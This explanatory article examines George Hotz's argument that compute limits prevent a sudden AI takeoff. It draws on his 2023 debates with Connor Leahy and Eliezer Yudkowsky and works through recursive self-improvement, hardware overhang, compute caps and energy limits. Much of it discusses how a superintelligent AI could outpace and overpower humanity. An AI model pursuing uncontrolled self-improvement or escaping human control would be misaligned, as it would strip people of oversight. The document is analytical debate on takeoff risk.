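# George Hotz's argument against fast AI takeoff: intelligence is bound by compute

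## Hard takeoff and Hotz's compute arithmetic before August 2023

George Hotz, an American programmer and company founder, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human beings, but not suddenly. He holds that intelligence is bound by compute, the amount of calculation available to a mind or a machine. In his view, AI can help to improve AI, but chips, energy and physical work limit how fast this happens. He defended this position in two public debates in August 2023, first with Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and then with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose account of a sudden takeoff he rejected.

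Hotz became known for hacking consumer electronics. In *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a June 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, the hosts recalled that he was the first person to unlock the iPhone and one of the first to run his own code on Sony's PlayStation 3, for which Sony sued him. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), a post on the blog he writes as geohot, he dated his hacking to 2007–2014 and described his whole career since then as work on AI. His first company, comma.ai, works on self-driving cars. His second, tiny corp, develops tinygrad, software that translates neural networks into instructions for chips, and in 2023 it was preparing to sell a $15,000 computer for running AI at home. He told Latent Space that he wanted tiny corp to lead in calculations per dollar and calculations per watt, "the two numbers that matter", and his case against a sudden takeoff uses much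 the same units.

### Compute, software and the feedback loop

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. One petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) FLOP per second. A project's compute depends on the speed of its machines and how long they run. The intelligence it produces depends on both compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much ability a program gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with ten times the chips, and software that does ten times as much with each operation, has a hundred times the effective compute, a gain of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

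Takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas, to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) describes the time between the two as the classic measure of takeoff speed, but adds that both terms are slippery. A hard takeoff takes hours, days or months, while a slow one takes years or decades.

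The argument for a hard takeoff turns on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI:

1. People build a program that does AI research about as well as they do.
2. The program finds a change to its own design that makes it more capable.
3. The more capable program is a better researcher, so it finds the next change sooner, or finds a bigger one.
4. The cycle repeats, each time from a higher starting point.

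Yudkowsky set out this case in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. He predicted a fast, local rise in capability, over weeks or hours, which he called "AI go FOOM". The later critique *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the idea as a jump of several orders of magnitude within days or hours, for example from the capability of one person to that of human civilization.

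The four steps do not determine how fast the program improves. If the first round takes twelve weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit within 24 weeks (12 + 6 + 3 + …). But if improvements get harder to find faster than the program gets better at finding them, each round takes longer and the process dies away. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that one of these extremes was likely, because steady improvement between them would require a delicate balance.

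If every round also includes a four-week wait for the chips to finish a training run, ten rounds take about 64 weeks and twenty take about 104. The total no longer converges, and a researcher who thinks faster can't shorten the wait. A compute limit can therefore prevent the explosion in its pure mathematical form and still allow a very fast takeoff. If each of the first ten rounds doubled the program's ability, it would be about a thousand times more able after 64 weeks. The length of the wait and the gain from each round are empirical questions that can't be answered from the structure of the loop alone.

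Yudkowsky did not think the loop required new chips. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* reports his view that an AI with human ability at human speed needs "ridiculously little compute". If so, the first program to reach human level will probably be inefficient and run on far more hardware than a good design would need. This surplus is called a hardware overhang. The program could become more capable by rewriting its own code to make better use of it.

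Gradualists doubt that a single discovery will make so much difference. Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, early AI speeds up research a little, later AI speeds it up more, and AI close to human level does most of the research, so the last stages pass much faster than the first. In a fast takeoff, some key insight might take AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. This dispute was fifteen years old by the time of Hotz's debates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over Hanson's side, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, though even he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

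In his July 2026 blog post *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz recalled reading Yudkowsky and concluding that a hard takeoff was coming. Making things changed his mind. At comma.ai he had to ship a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he found that reality has "lots of finicky details".

### A person of compute

Before the debates, Hotz had worked out a way to measure intelligence in computing power. *A Person of Compute* (2023), his April blog post, defined one person as 20 PFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. This equalled the speed of 64 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time, which fitted in a single rack and drew about 30 kilowatts. He used the same figure when he spoke to Latent Space in June, describing the cluster of about 30 PFLOPS that comma.ai had just built for roughly half a million dollars as "a person and a half".

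The unit can also measure work. Meta trained the largest version of its language model LLaMA on 2,048 A100s, the equivalent of 32 people, for about three weeks, or about two person-years. Hotz put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100 person-years.

*A Person of Compute* compares the largest computer anyone could afford with the whole human species. Hotz estimated that a person of compute cost $250,000 on a tight budget. He took the International Space Station, at $100 billion, as the most expensive object ever built. The same money would buy 400,000 people of compute, or 8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which he called a Tampa, after the city in Florida. At 30 kilowatts per person, the machine would draw 12 gigawatts, about the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Eight billion people come to 20,000 Tampas, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP per second, a unit called a Humanity.

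To estimate when $100 billion would buy a Humanity, Hotz listed the speeds of Nvidia's top gaming cards, which rose from 11.3 trillion FLOP per second in 2016 to 82.6 trillion in 2022. That is a factor of 7.3 in six years, or a doubling about every two years, though he conceded that the last card "cheated a bit" by using much more power. The required 20,000-fold increase would take 14.3 doublings, or about 29 years. Hotz wrote 24, which doesn't match his own doubling time, but both figures give a date around 2050.

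Each doubling of the budget is worth two years of waiting for better hardware, so a rich buyer can get more compute sooner, up to the limit of the budget. By this reckoning, Google's machine, rated at 450 people, was a computer from 24 years in the future. The jump from one person's capability to a civilization's, which the critic of Yudkowsky gave as an example of foom, is a factor of eight billion in these units, or 33 doublings. On a constant budget, that would take 66 years of hardware progress. Nobody can build or buy that much hardware in a week, so a takeoff in days would have to come almost entirely from software.

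Hotz's count depends entirely on the 20 PFLOPS figure, which he stipulated without deriving it. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a twentieth of Hotz's figure, is enough to match the human brain at its tasks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses the same number per person and puts all of humanity at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites much higher estimates from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 projected 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ for a computer emulation of a brain, depending on how much biological detail it has to reproduce. Emulating a brain may well take far more arithmetic than matching its performance, so these higher figures are poor guides to what AI requires. The table repeats Hotz's calculation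 with each number, keeping his price and a two-year doubling.

| FLOP per second for one person | Source | People in a $100 billion machine | Years until that money buys a Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Open Philanthropy | 8 million | 20 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | geohot | 400,000 | 29 |
| 10¹⁸ | AI Impacts | 8,000 | 40 |
| 10²² | AI Impacts | 0.8 | 66 |
| 10²⁵ | AI Impacts | 0.0008 | 86 |

Because growth is exponential, a 20-fold error in the brain figure shifts the dates by only about nine years, and no row produces a takeoff in months.

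But every row also makes the much more doubtful assumption that the software of 2050 will get no more out of each operation than the software of 2023 did. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, puts algorithmic progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, while Hotz's hardware trend supplies only about 0.15. Together they would increase effective compute enough to close the gap between a Tampa and a Humanity, 4.3 orders of magnitude, in under seven years. Aschenbrenner also argues that automated researchers could produce five or more orders of magnitude in a single year, which would close the gap within that year even on the old chips. The crux is whether they could do so with a limited supply of chips for their experiments, which Hotz's arithmetic does not address because it holds software constant.

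Hotz knew that software improves. He told Latent Space that training had "gotten a lot better" at constant compute, and he credited tricks such as batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range, and better ways of encoding word order. When one of the hosts brought up the programmer John Carmack's guess that AI was about six insights away from its goal, Hotz said he expected those insights to come more or less by luck. He also endorsed *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing compute keep beating methods that researchers engineer by hand. Someone who believes this will naturally focus on hardware. But Sutton's claim is about decades of research by humans, which is weak evidence about how much waste a far better programmer would find in existing code. By November 2026, Hotz himself was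 writing in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* that a massive amount of software is badly unoptimized, and that recursive self-improvement scared him more than before.

### What Hotz already granted

In the Latent Space interview, Hotz said that machines would replace everything in about 20 years, as tools kept getting better until they replaced their users. *A Person of Compute* gives 2038 as his "lifelong estimate" for what most people would consider the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. His doublings would put one person of compute into a desktop computer at about the same time, around 2040. He closed the post by wishing that it would all happen sooner.

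Hotz thought compute was necessary for AGI but not sufficient. In June 2023, he told Lex Fridman that even a future GPT-12 would not be AGI if its makers trained it only to predict text (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He thought AGI would probably require reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in elaborate environments. He still expected machines to surpass humans, because Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was continuing, while humans had hardly changed between 1980 and 2020.

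He also expected superintelligence to arrive long before machines could survive on their own. He told Fridman that a bird can feed itself and reproduce in the wild, whereas a robot that copied itself would have to carry a chip factory, which depends on most of the world's economy. This limits only what AI can do without people. Hotz still expected AI to destroy "everything we call society today", though not the species, and he thought the danger was humans using the machines to manipulate others. His example was a video feed that nobody can look away from. He estimated that the feeds of 2023 had about one Humanity of intelligence behind them, and said that once the figure reached a hundred, "you're done".

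## 3 August 2023: Connor Leahy and the possibility of a far better algorithm

On 3 August 2023, Hotz and Leahy debated for an hour and a half on Tim Scarfe's podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. They agreed on much, including that advanced AI would be dangerous. Hotz feared that a small group would have a superintelligence and he would not. He compared such a group to a chicken farmer, who rules the chickens because he is more intelligent. Leahy doubted that any group would reach that position, because nobody knew how to control a superintelligence.

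About half an hour in, Hotz asked whether there would be a hard takeoff. Leahy said he thought it unlikely but couldn't rule it out. It could happen if some undiscovered algorithm were orders of magnitude better than anything in use, so that a mobile phone had enough compute for human-level intelligence. The algorithm would also have to be "not deep in the tech tree", meaning that people had happened to miss it and an early AGI would find it. Hotz agreed that something like this was potentially plausible. It would mean an enormous hardware overhang, with the world's existing chips 10,000 or a million times more effective than anyone had thought.

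He still didn't expect it, for reasons that he gave at different points in the debate:

1. Hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, as the history of factoring algorithms shows.
2. A gain of 10⁶ or 10⁹ from software alone would therefore shock him.
3. One new algorithm might give a tenfold advantage, but not a millionfold one.
4. Even a real discovery takes years to turn into production.

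The last claim came up when the conversation turned to a superconductor made from lead and copper. Hotz allowed ten years for scaling up the manufacture of such a material, and said he had learned this from running a company. That is a reasonable guess for a new material, but it is much less convincing for an algorithm, which existing chips can run as soon as someone has written the code.

### What factoring records can show

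Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. The widely used encryption system RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Factoring records have dates, and anyone can check an answer by division, so factoring looks like a good place to measure progress.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) collected factoring records to learn how an intelligence explosion might unfold. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used to set a record had also risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. Hotz's example therefore doesn't establish his claim.

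Other fields support it better. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in chess, Go and several physics simulations to hardware. Across the fields she studied, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers and found less even progress. About half of all algorithm families hardly improved, while those that did typically matched or beat Moore's law, at least on problems of moderate size.

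But hardware improved by many orders of magnitude over these decades, so software that kept pace with it did too. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* reports that in 25 years, better software alone made it a million times faster to solve sparse linear systems, which are large sets of equations with mostly zero coefficients. For the N-body problem, which is to calculate the motion of many objects that attract each other, the gain from software was 10¹⁰ in 30 years. Both gains equal or exceed the figure that would shock Hotz. Grace warns that people tend to pick such cases because the progress was fast. Even in these cases, software improved only about twofold a year, so they are no evidence for a sudden jump, but they do show that an early method can waste all but a millionth of its compute. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites estimates close to Aschenbrenner's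 half an order of magnitude a year, which would add up to a millionfold gain in 10 to 13 years.

All these rates come from research done by humans. Grace thought they might be a poor guide once software minds did the work, since such minds could be more productive and attract far more investment. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, she wrote, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. An explosion that took only half a year would be a hard takeoff.

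The example is odder still because Hotz had told the Lex Fridman Podcast that June that he thought factoring was "in P", meaning that an ordinary computer could do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. Nobody has published such a method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that Shor's algorithm achieves this only on a kind of quantum computer that nobody has yet built. If Hotz is right, Leahy's scenario is true of Hotz's own field, because there is an undiscovered algorithm whose advantage over the known ones keeps growing with the length of the number, until it is more than a million times faster. However, RSA dates from 1977, and nearly fifty years of public effort have not produced the algorithm, so a vast improvement can exist and still take decades to find.

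Factoring in 2026 has mostly gone as Hotz would expect. *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* in Scientific American reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September. The previous RSA number, ten digits shorter, was factored in 2020, and one of the researchers behind that record expected the new one to take about three times as much computation. Also in September, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored a 270-digit number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. It required no new algorithm. In November, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers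 had found less computationally demanding ways both to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures with them. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) put the saving at a factor of 3.5, which is much nearer to ten than to a million.

One result from September points the other way. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring anything, which cuts the necessary computing by orders of magnitude. Anyone who watched only the factoring records would have missed it. An AI researcher could likewise find a route to intelligence that no trend in existing methods would reveal. The public record may also be out of date. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that in December Britain's National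 Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery that affects encryption algorithms in use, but declined to name the algorithms.

### Chimpanzees and the "dumbest possible way"

Leahy next argued that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans have gone to the Moon. He could imagine a modest increase in scale similarly bringing an enormous increase in ability in AI. Hotz said he agreed and moved on to regulation.

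Hotz conceded more than he seems to have noticed. If brain-equivalents of compute measure intelligence, three or four chimpanzees together should be as intelligent as one person. A factor of four is two doublings of hardware, or about four years at the rate Hotz used. If the gap in ability between chimpanzees and people can appear within two doublings, a smooth rise in compute can still produce an abrupt change in what machines do.

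Brain size may not be the whole explanation, though. *New report*, which announces Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives his view that hominid brains grew because extra brain was becoming more valuable, presumably thanks to better wiring. On this account, our ancestors got a better algorithm along with more compute, which fits Leahy's case. But the change was quick only by the standards of evolution, and people with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone built a rocket.

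Leahy relied on that delay in his next argument. He said GPT-3 and GPT-4 were the "dumbest possible way to build AI". He asked Hotz which would make the more dangerous weapon in a workshop full of tools, a person of today or a person of 10,000 years ago. The two hardly differ genetically, but the modern person has better methods, such as reasoning about causes and reading books, which Leahy called software updates. He thought people still do science badly, so a system with less compute than a human brain might outdo humanity if it had much better methods, never tired and could memorise any amount of data. He argued that a training run the size of GPT-3's or GPT-4's might be enough to produce such a system.

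Hotz doubted that existing methods were so wasteful. He said chess programs beat people but do nothing except play chess, and nobody has raised a child to do only that. He suggested that a person who stared at chess positions every night might beat the computer again. "Maybe we're losing 10 X," he concluded, "but we're not losing a million X." He had no measurements to support either number, and his suggestion that such a person might beat the computer is conjecture.

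Hotz later returned to the comparison with ancient people. He said that very few modern humans have access to science, and that he would bet on the average man of 20,000 years ago, who knew how to live in the woods. Leahy agreed, which didn't weaken his example, because it was about making weapons. The example shows that better methods can get vastly more out of the same brain. But a large population took thousands of years to find those methods, partly by trial and error in the physical world. A language model learns them from its training text without repeating that work. Neither man had evidence on whether it could find the next set quickly.

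### A thousand copies

An hour into the debate, Leahy offered a scenario that didn't need a millionfold algorithm. He and Hotz discover in their basements an algorithm that is ten times better, good enough to match the mathematician John von Neumann on one "tiny box", tiny corp's $15,000 computer. They buy a thousand boxes. The thousand von Neumanns then improve their own efficiency by a further factor of two, five or ten. With the highest of these figures, the multiplication goes as follows:

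| Step | Factor | Kind of gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better algorithm | 10 | Software | 10 |
| A thousand machines | 1,000 | Purchased hardware | 10,000 |
| The copies improve their own efficiency | 10 | Software | 100,000 |

The better algorithm accounts for a factor of 100, and buying 1,000 boxes for $15 million accounts for the other factor of 1,000. The combined factor of 100,000 is relative to a single box running the old program. Against a rival running the old program on 1,000 boxes, the advantage is a factor of 100. A company running the old program on 100,000 boxes would have equal capability.

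This supports Hotz in some ways. Neither software gain is larger than he found believable, and any rich competitor can match the biggest factor by buying machines. A thousand von Neumanns are also closer to a large research institute than to one mind a thousand times better than von Neumann's. Chess programs' ratings also rose in a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, according to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, so if AI ability behaves like a chess rating, it would rise by about 17 equal steps. That could be a great deal, but it is far less than a 100,000-fold increase in intelligence.

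Still, Leahy gains more from the calculation, because he no longer needs the algorithm that Hotz refused to believe in. By Hotz's own reckoning, buying a thousand times the hardware saves 20 years of waiting for faster chips. The last factor of ten comes from recursive self-improvement, which need not stop after one round, and six tenfold gains make a million. Hotz's distinction between ten and a million is plausible for a single discovery, but how fast a series of discoveries could reach a million depends on how long each one takes. Hotz never answered the arithmetic, because the conversation turned to whether federal agents or extremists who want AI to replace humanity would be the worse owners of the machines.

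### When Hotz would worry

Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the compute that anyone could use to train a model, and Hotz said he "kind of" agreed. But he thought a limit anywhere near GPT-3 or GPT-4 was far too low. He compared those models to fast freelancers on Fiverr, and even a few von Neumanns would not have worried him. He thought things would get scary when someone could do a humanity's worth of training in 24 hours. If this means matching eight billion brains for one day, it is about 22 million person-years, or some 220,000 times his estimate for GPT-4. He also described it as the compute of two million years of human civilisation, which would be far more.

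Leahy defended a low limit as ordinary caution. He argued that with all of humanity at stake, people should take a few years to understand what they are building. Hotz replied that Leahy was assuming the world is safe without AI, when thousands of nuclear weapons might destroy it at any minute. Hotz thought a pause would do more harm than good.

Hotz's worry also depended on how a model learned. Language models didn't scare him, because they learn from human writing and repeat it "mushed around a little bit". He would be more frightened of a system as good as GPT-4 that had learned from a few simple rules, as Google DeepMind's MuZero learned board games by playing against itself. Leahy felt the same. Hotz already believed AGI would probably require reinforcement learning, so he expected developers to move towards the kind of system that alarmed him.

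Instead of Leahy's fixed limit, Hotz proposed capping each actor's share of the world's compute, so the total could keep growing. In a 51 percent attack on a cryptocurrency, someone who controls most of the network's computing power rewrites the record of payments. Hotz wanted to prevent a similar attack on the world by any organisation, and especially by any single training run. He suggested that the cap might be as low as 20 percent.

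The proposal follows from his view that nobody can have a much better algorithm than everyone else, in which case spreading out the chips also spreads out the power. But whether the cap works depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose one organisation holds 20 percent of the world's compute and has software ten times better than everyone else's. Its effective compute is 10 × 0.2 = 2, while the rest of the world has 0.8, so it controls 71 percent of the total. Keeping it below half would require a cap of about 9 percent, or about one part in a million if its software were a million times better. The tenfold gain that Hotz found believable is therefore enough to defeat his cap, unless everyone gets the algorithm.

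Hotz wanted everyone to have any far better algorithm that was found. When Leahy said that some companies had very large software advantages, Hotz suggested forcing them to publish. He said that if he discovered a tenfold improvement, he would immediately post it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because otherwise government agents would come and take it.

Leahy thought that this would make matters worse. He estimated that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world" if they found the right software. Most of them must therefore hold too small a share for any reasonable cap to affect, and publication would give them the software they lacked. Hotz asked how the world would break, and said that many other powerful AIs would stand in the way of a rogue one. Leahy pointed out that there would be no others at first, since somebody has to discover the algorithm before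 anyone can share it. Hotz protested that this ruined his entire assumption, and said "yes, we have a real problem" if only the two of them had it.

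## 15 August 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, energy limits and whether speed matters

On 10 August 2023, a week after debating Leahy, Hotz published the blog post *There Is No Hard Takeoff*. He linked to it again in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, where he wrote that there was "still no hard takeoff". His reasons there were mostly physical. In the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an AI takes off because it discovers the "correlation effect", a quantum trick for manipulating matter. Hotz answered that no such effect exists. He added that a chip takes three months to make with little human involvement, so a faster mind would save little time.

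Hotz debated Yudkowsky on 15 August. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, moderated the 90-minute debate and streamed it live on Twitter and YouTube. Patel promised at the start to stay mostly out of the way (Glasp, *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?*, 2023), and he let Hotz choose most of the topics. Patel has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

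Hotz began by conceding that recursive self-improvement was possible and accepting the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, including harmful ones. But he did not believe that intelligence could go critical on a server farm, like a nuclear chain reaction, and then kill everyone with tiny robots made of diamond. He called this an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

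### Why Yudkowsky said foom was not a crux

Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on such a fast rise. He said a large enough gap in ability between people and machines would kill people, however long it took to open, and asked Hotz how big a gap would be enough. Later he compared people to planets, some AIs to moons and others to suns. The moons could help the planets, but no number of moons and planets together would outweigh a sun.

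One of Hotz's own examples fits this reply well. He suggested that if aliens showed up on Earth, humanity would be dead. Yudkowsky gave unknown aliens about a five percent chance of being nice, but he agreed that anything able to cross interstellar space would be able to kill us. The aliens would be just as dangerous on arrival even if they had taken a million years to become intelligent.

Hotz still treated the reply as a concession. Several times he said they agreed there would be no foom, and each time Yudkowsky answered that he did not agree and only thought the question was not a crux. In his closing remarks, Hotz said he had come to argue against a foom in under ten years and that the debate had ruled one out. Yudkowsky corrected him again. They did agree that progress would not be strictly hyperbolic, meaning it would not reach infinity at a finite date, though Yudkowsky thought it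 might come close enough in practice.

Hotz and Yudkowsky therefore left their disagreement about foom largely unexamined. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer complains that the two men passed over it too quickly. Miessler (2023) similarly complains in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that they failed to isolate their disagreements and settle them one at a time.

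Yudkowsky was right about the logic. If a sudden takeoff is one of several routes to disaster, ruling it out leaves the others open. Hotz's approach would work against a story in which every step is necessary, such as the one about the server farm and the diamond robots. It doesn't work against the claim about gaps, because Yudkowsky had dropped the sudden takeoff from his premises. When Hotz asked about AIs rewriting their own source code, Yudkowsky said he no longer brought it up because it strained belief and his argument didn't need it.

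Speed does affect one kind of gap, though. Suppose that the leading AI is six months ahead of its rivals and that everyone's effective compute doubles at the same rate:

- If it doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times as much as its rivals.
- If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much.
- If it doubles every week, the leader has about 67 million times as much.

So the pace largely determines whether one AI can overpower all the others, but at any steady rate of growth AIs in general will eventually leave unaided humans behind. Hotz said he would have AIs and other people on his side in a fight. A slow takeoff makes this more plausible, provided some of the strong AIs would side with him.

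### What people could do with more time

Yudkowsky asked several times why timing mattered. Hotz first answered that timing tells people when to shut AI down. He compared AI with the economy, whose growth is mostly welcome, and asked how fast would be too fast. Yudkowsky said this depended on what was growing, and that he was happy to see almost anything grow except things like weapons, viruses and computer chips.

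Hotz next answered that time would let people solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky laughed. He said that the takeoff wouldn't be that slow, and that he had seen the people working on the problem and they were not going to solve it. Hotz then said that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before they did anything, and he thought they would be right to ask.

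Yudkowsky's joke about alignment researchers implies that speed matters. If the problem is that they are too slow or not good enough, a longer takeoff would help at least a little. He also needed to claim that no realistic takeoff would last long enough. His evidence for that was his own opinion of the field, and Hotz did not press him on it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a better case for the value of time than Hotz did. In a slow takeoff, people can see that something terrifying is happening before it becomes catastrophic. They can test AIs slightly below human level and bring in governments, and they don't have to get everything right in advance. According to the same essay, a slow transition would also be muddled and hard to control, like most large changes. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI built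 its strategy on the assumption that this path is the safest.

All these benefits depend on people noticing where they are in the process. Yudkowsky said that the timing and order of new abilities are much harder to predict than the endpoint, and that nobody would know exactly when AGI was about to arrive. Hotz had no good answer. The viewer's critique agrees with Hotz that timelines matter but accuses him of arguing from ignorance, because he went from not knowing when AGI would arrive to assuming it was decades away.

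Hotz predicted that there would be no superintelligence within ten years, or before August 2033. Asked how he knew, he conceded that prediction was hard and cited his own 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. It was a weak example, because driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix by the time of the debate. He also allowed that AIs might surpass humans at all tasks within ten years, including designing AI and manipulating people, though fifty years wouldn't surprise him either. The two statements are compatible if superintelligence means something far beyond human level. But an AI that designs AI better than people do is enough to start the self-improvement loop, so Hotz was granting that the loop might begin by 2033 and expecting it to run slowly after that.

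The bet was in line with his earlier dates. USENIX's *George Hotz*, a speaker biography for a 2016 conference, records his belief that "we have about 19 years left on this planet", or until about 2035. By November 2026 his confidence had slipped. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* he reported that one model wrote better small blocks of code than he did. Another beat him at part of his own job of making AI run faster, writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. Earlier in the year he had expected progress from the current methods to level off, and he now called that expectation "dumb". None of this refutes a forecast about superintelligence that still had almost seven years to run.

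The argument about timing has also continued since the debate. Cotra suspects that people who worry little about AI in 2026 often expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and materials would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. If she is right, Hotz had found the main point of disagreement, though Yudkowsky thought otherwise. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, is closer to Yudkowsky, since he doubts that discussions of AI safety should center on an explosion. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, the two researchers Patel brought together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), are also closer to Yudkowsky. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029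 at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo puts it above 50, but both say that the world needs a plan in either case.

Shutting AI down would require somebody with the power to do it. Yudkowsky confirmed in the debate that he wanted international control over AI chips, and both men agreed that a centre with such control sounded terrifying. Hotz wrote in November 2026 that he would support a pause if it could happen "magically", but he feared that a real one would concentrate power. This weakens his first answer, because knowing when to shut AI down is of little use to someone who opposes every practical means of doing it.

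### How close a brain comes to the physical limit

More than an hour into the debate, Hotz asked how close the human brain is to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information at a given temperature. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude away from it. Hotz thought that computers were close to the limit and that brains might be at it. If brains were at the limit, an AI that erased as many bits as a brain could not run on less power.

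The limit equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which is enough for at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, erasures per second.

In the debate, Hotz credited the brain with about 10¹⁶ operations per second, half of his "person" unit of compute. If each operation erases one bit, the brain uses about 700,000 times the minimum energy, or nearly six orders of magnitude more, which is close to Yudkowsky's estimate. But one bit is probably too few, because even a simple multiplication produces many intermediate results that have to be erased. At a hundred bits per operation, the gap shrinks to about four orders of magnitude.

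| Brain's operations per second | Bits erased per operation | Energy used, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 7,000,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 | 7,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 70 |

Hotz's low figure for the brain's compute is inconsistent with his claim that the brain is at the limit. At a hundred bits per operation, a brain at the limit would perform about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 3,400 times his own figure for a person of compute. The higher figure would have helped his case for a slow takeoff, because it would have delayed his $100 billion Humanity by about 23 years.

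He might have defended a weaker claim, that brains may be near the best that biology can do but far from the best that physics allows. The Landauer limit is an ideal minimum, and a warm, wet cell has to use much more energy than that to send a reliable signal. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* is part of a longer written dispute about this kind of brain efficiency. Yudkowsky thought it biologically implausible that brains were at the Landauer limit itself, and the arithmetic supports him.

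Hotz also said that humans are much more energy-efficient than computers, which can be true however far both are from the limit. At 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and 20 watts, a brain uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. Hotz's rack of 64 A100s, at 30 kilowatts, uses 1,500 times as much. Nvidia's later B200 chip does about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on roughly 1,000 watts, so it still uses about 450 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Even with Carlsmith's lower estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, the B200 uses over 20 times as much. It also uses more than a hundred million times the Landauer minimum for one bit, so Hotz was wrong to put computers close to the limit.

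His correct point is evidence against a low ceiling on AI. If chips ever became as efficient as brains, the 12-gigawatt machine Hotz imagined would have the compute of 600 million people instead of 400,000. The Landauer limit also concerns energy, not how fast a mind can think. A brain is limited to 20 watts, while a data centre can draw millions of times more.

Energy is better evidence about the pace of takeoff, because new power plants, like new chips, take far longer than a week to build. This supports Hotz's view even without the Landauer limit, but it doesn't account for software improvements, which he and Leahy had argued about.

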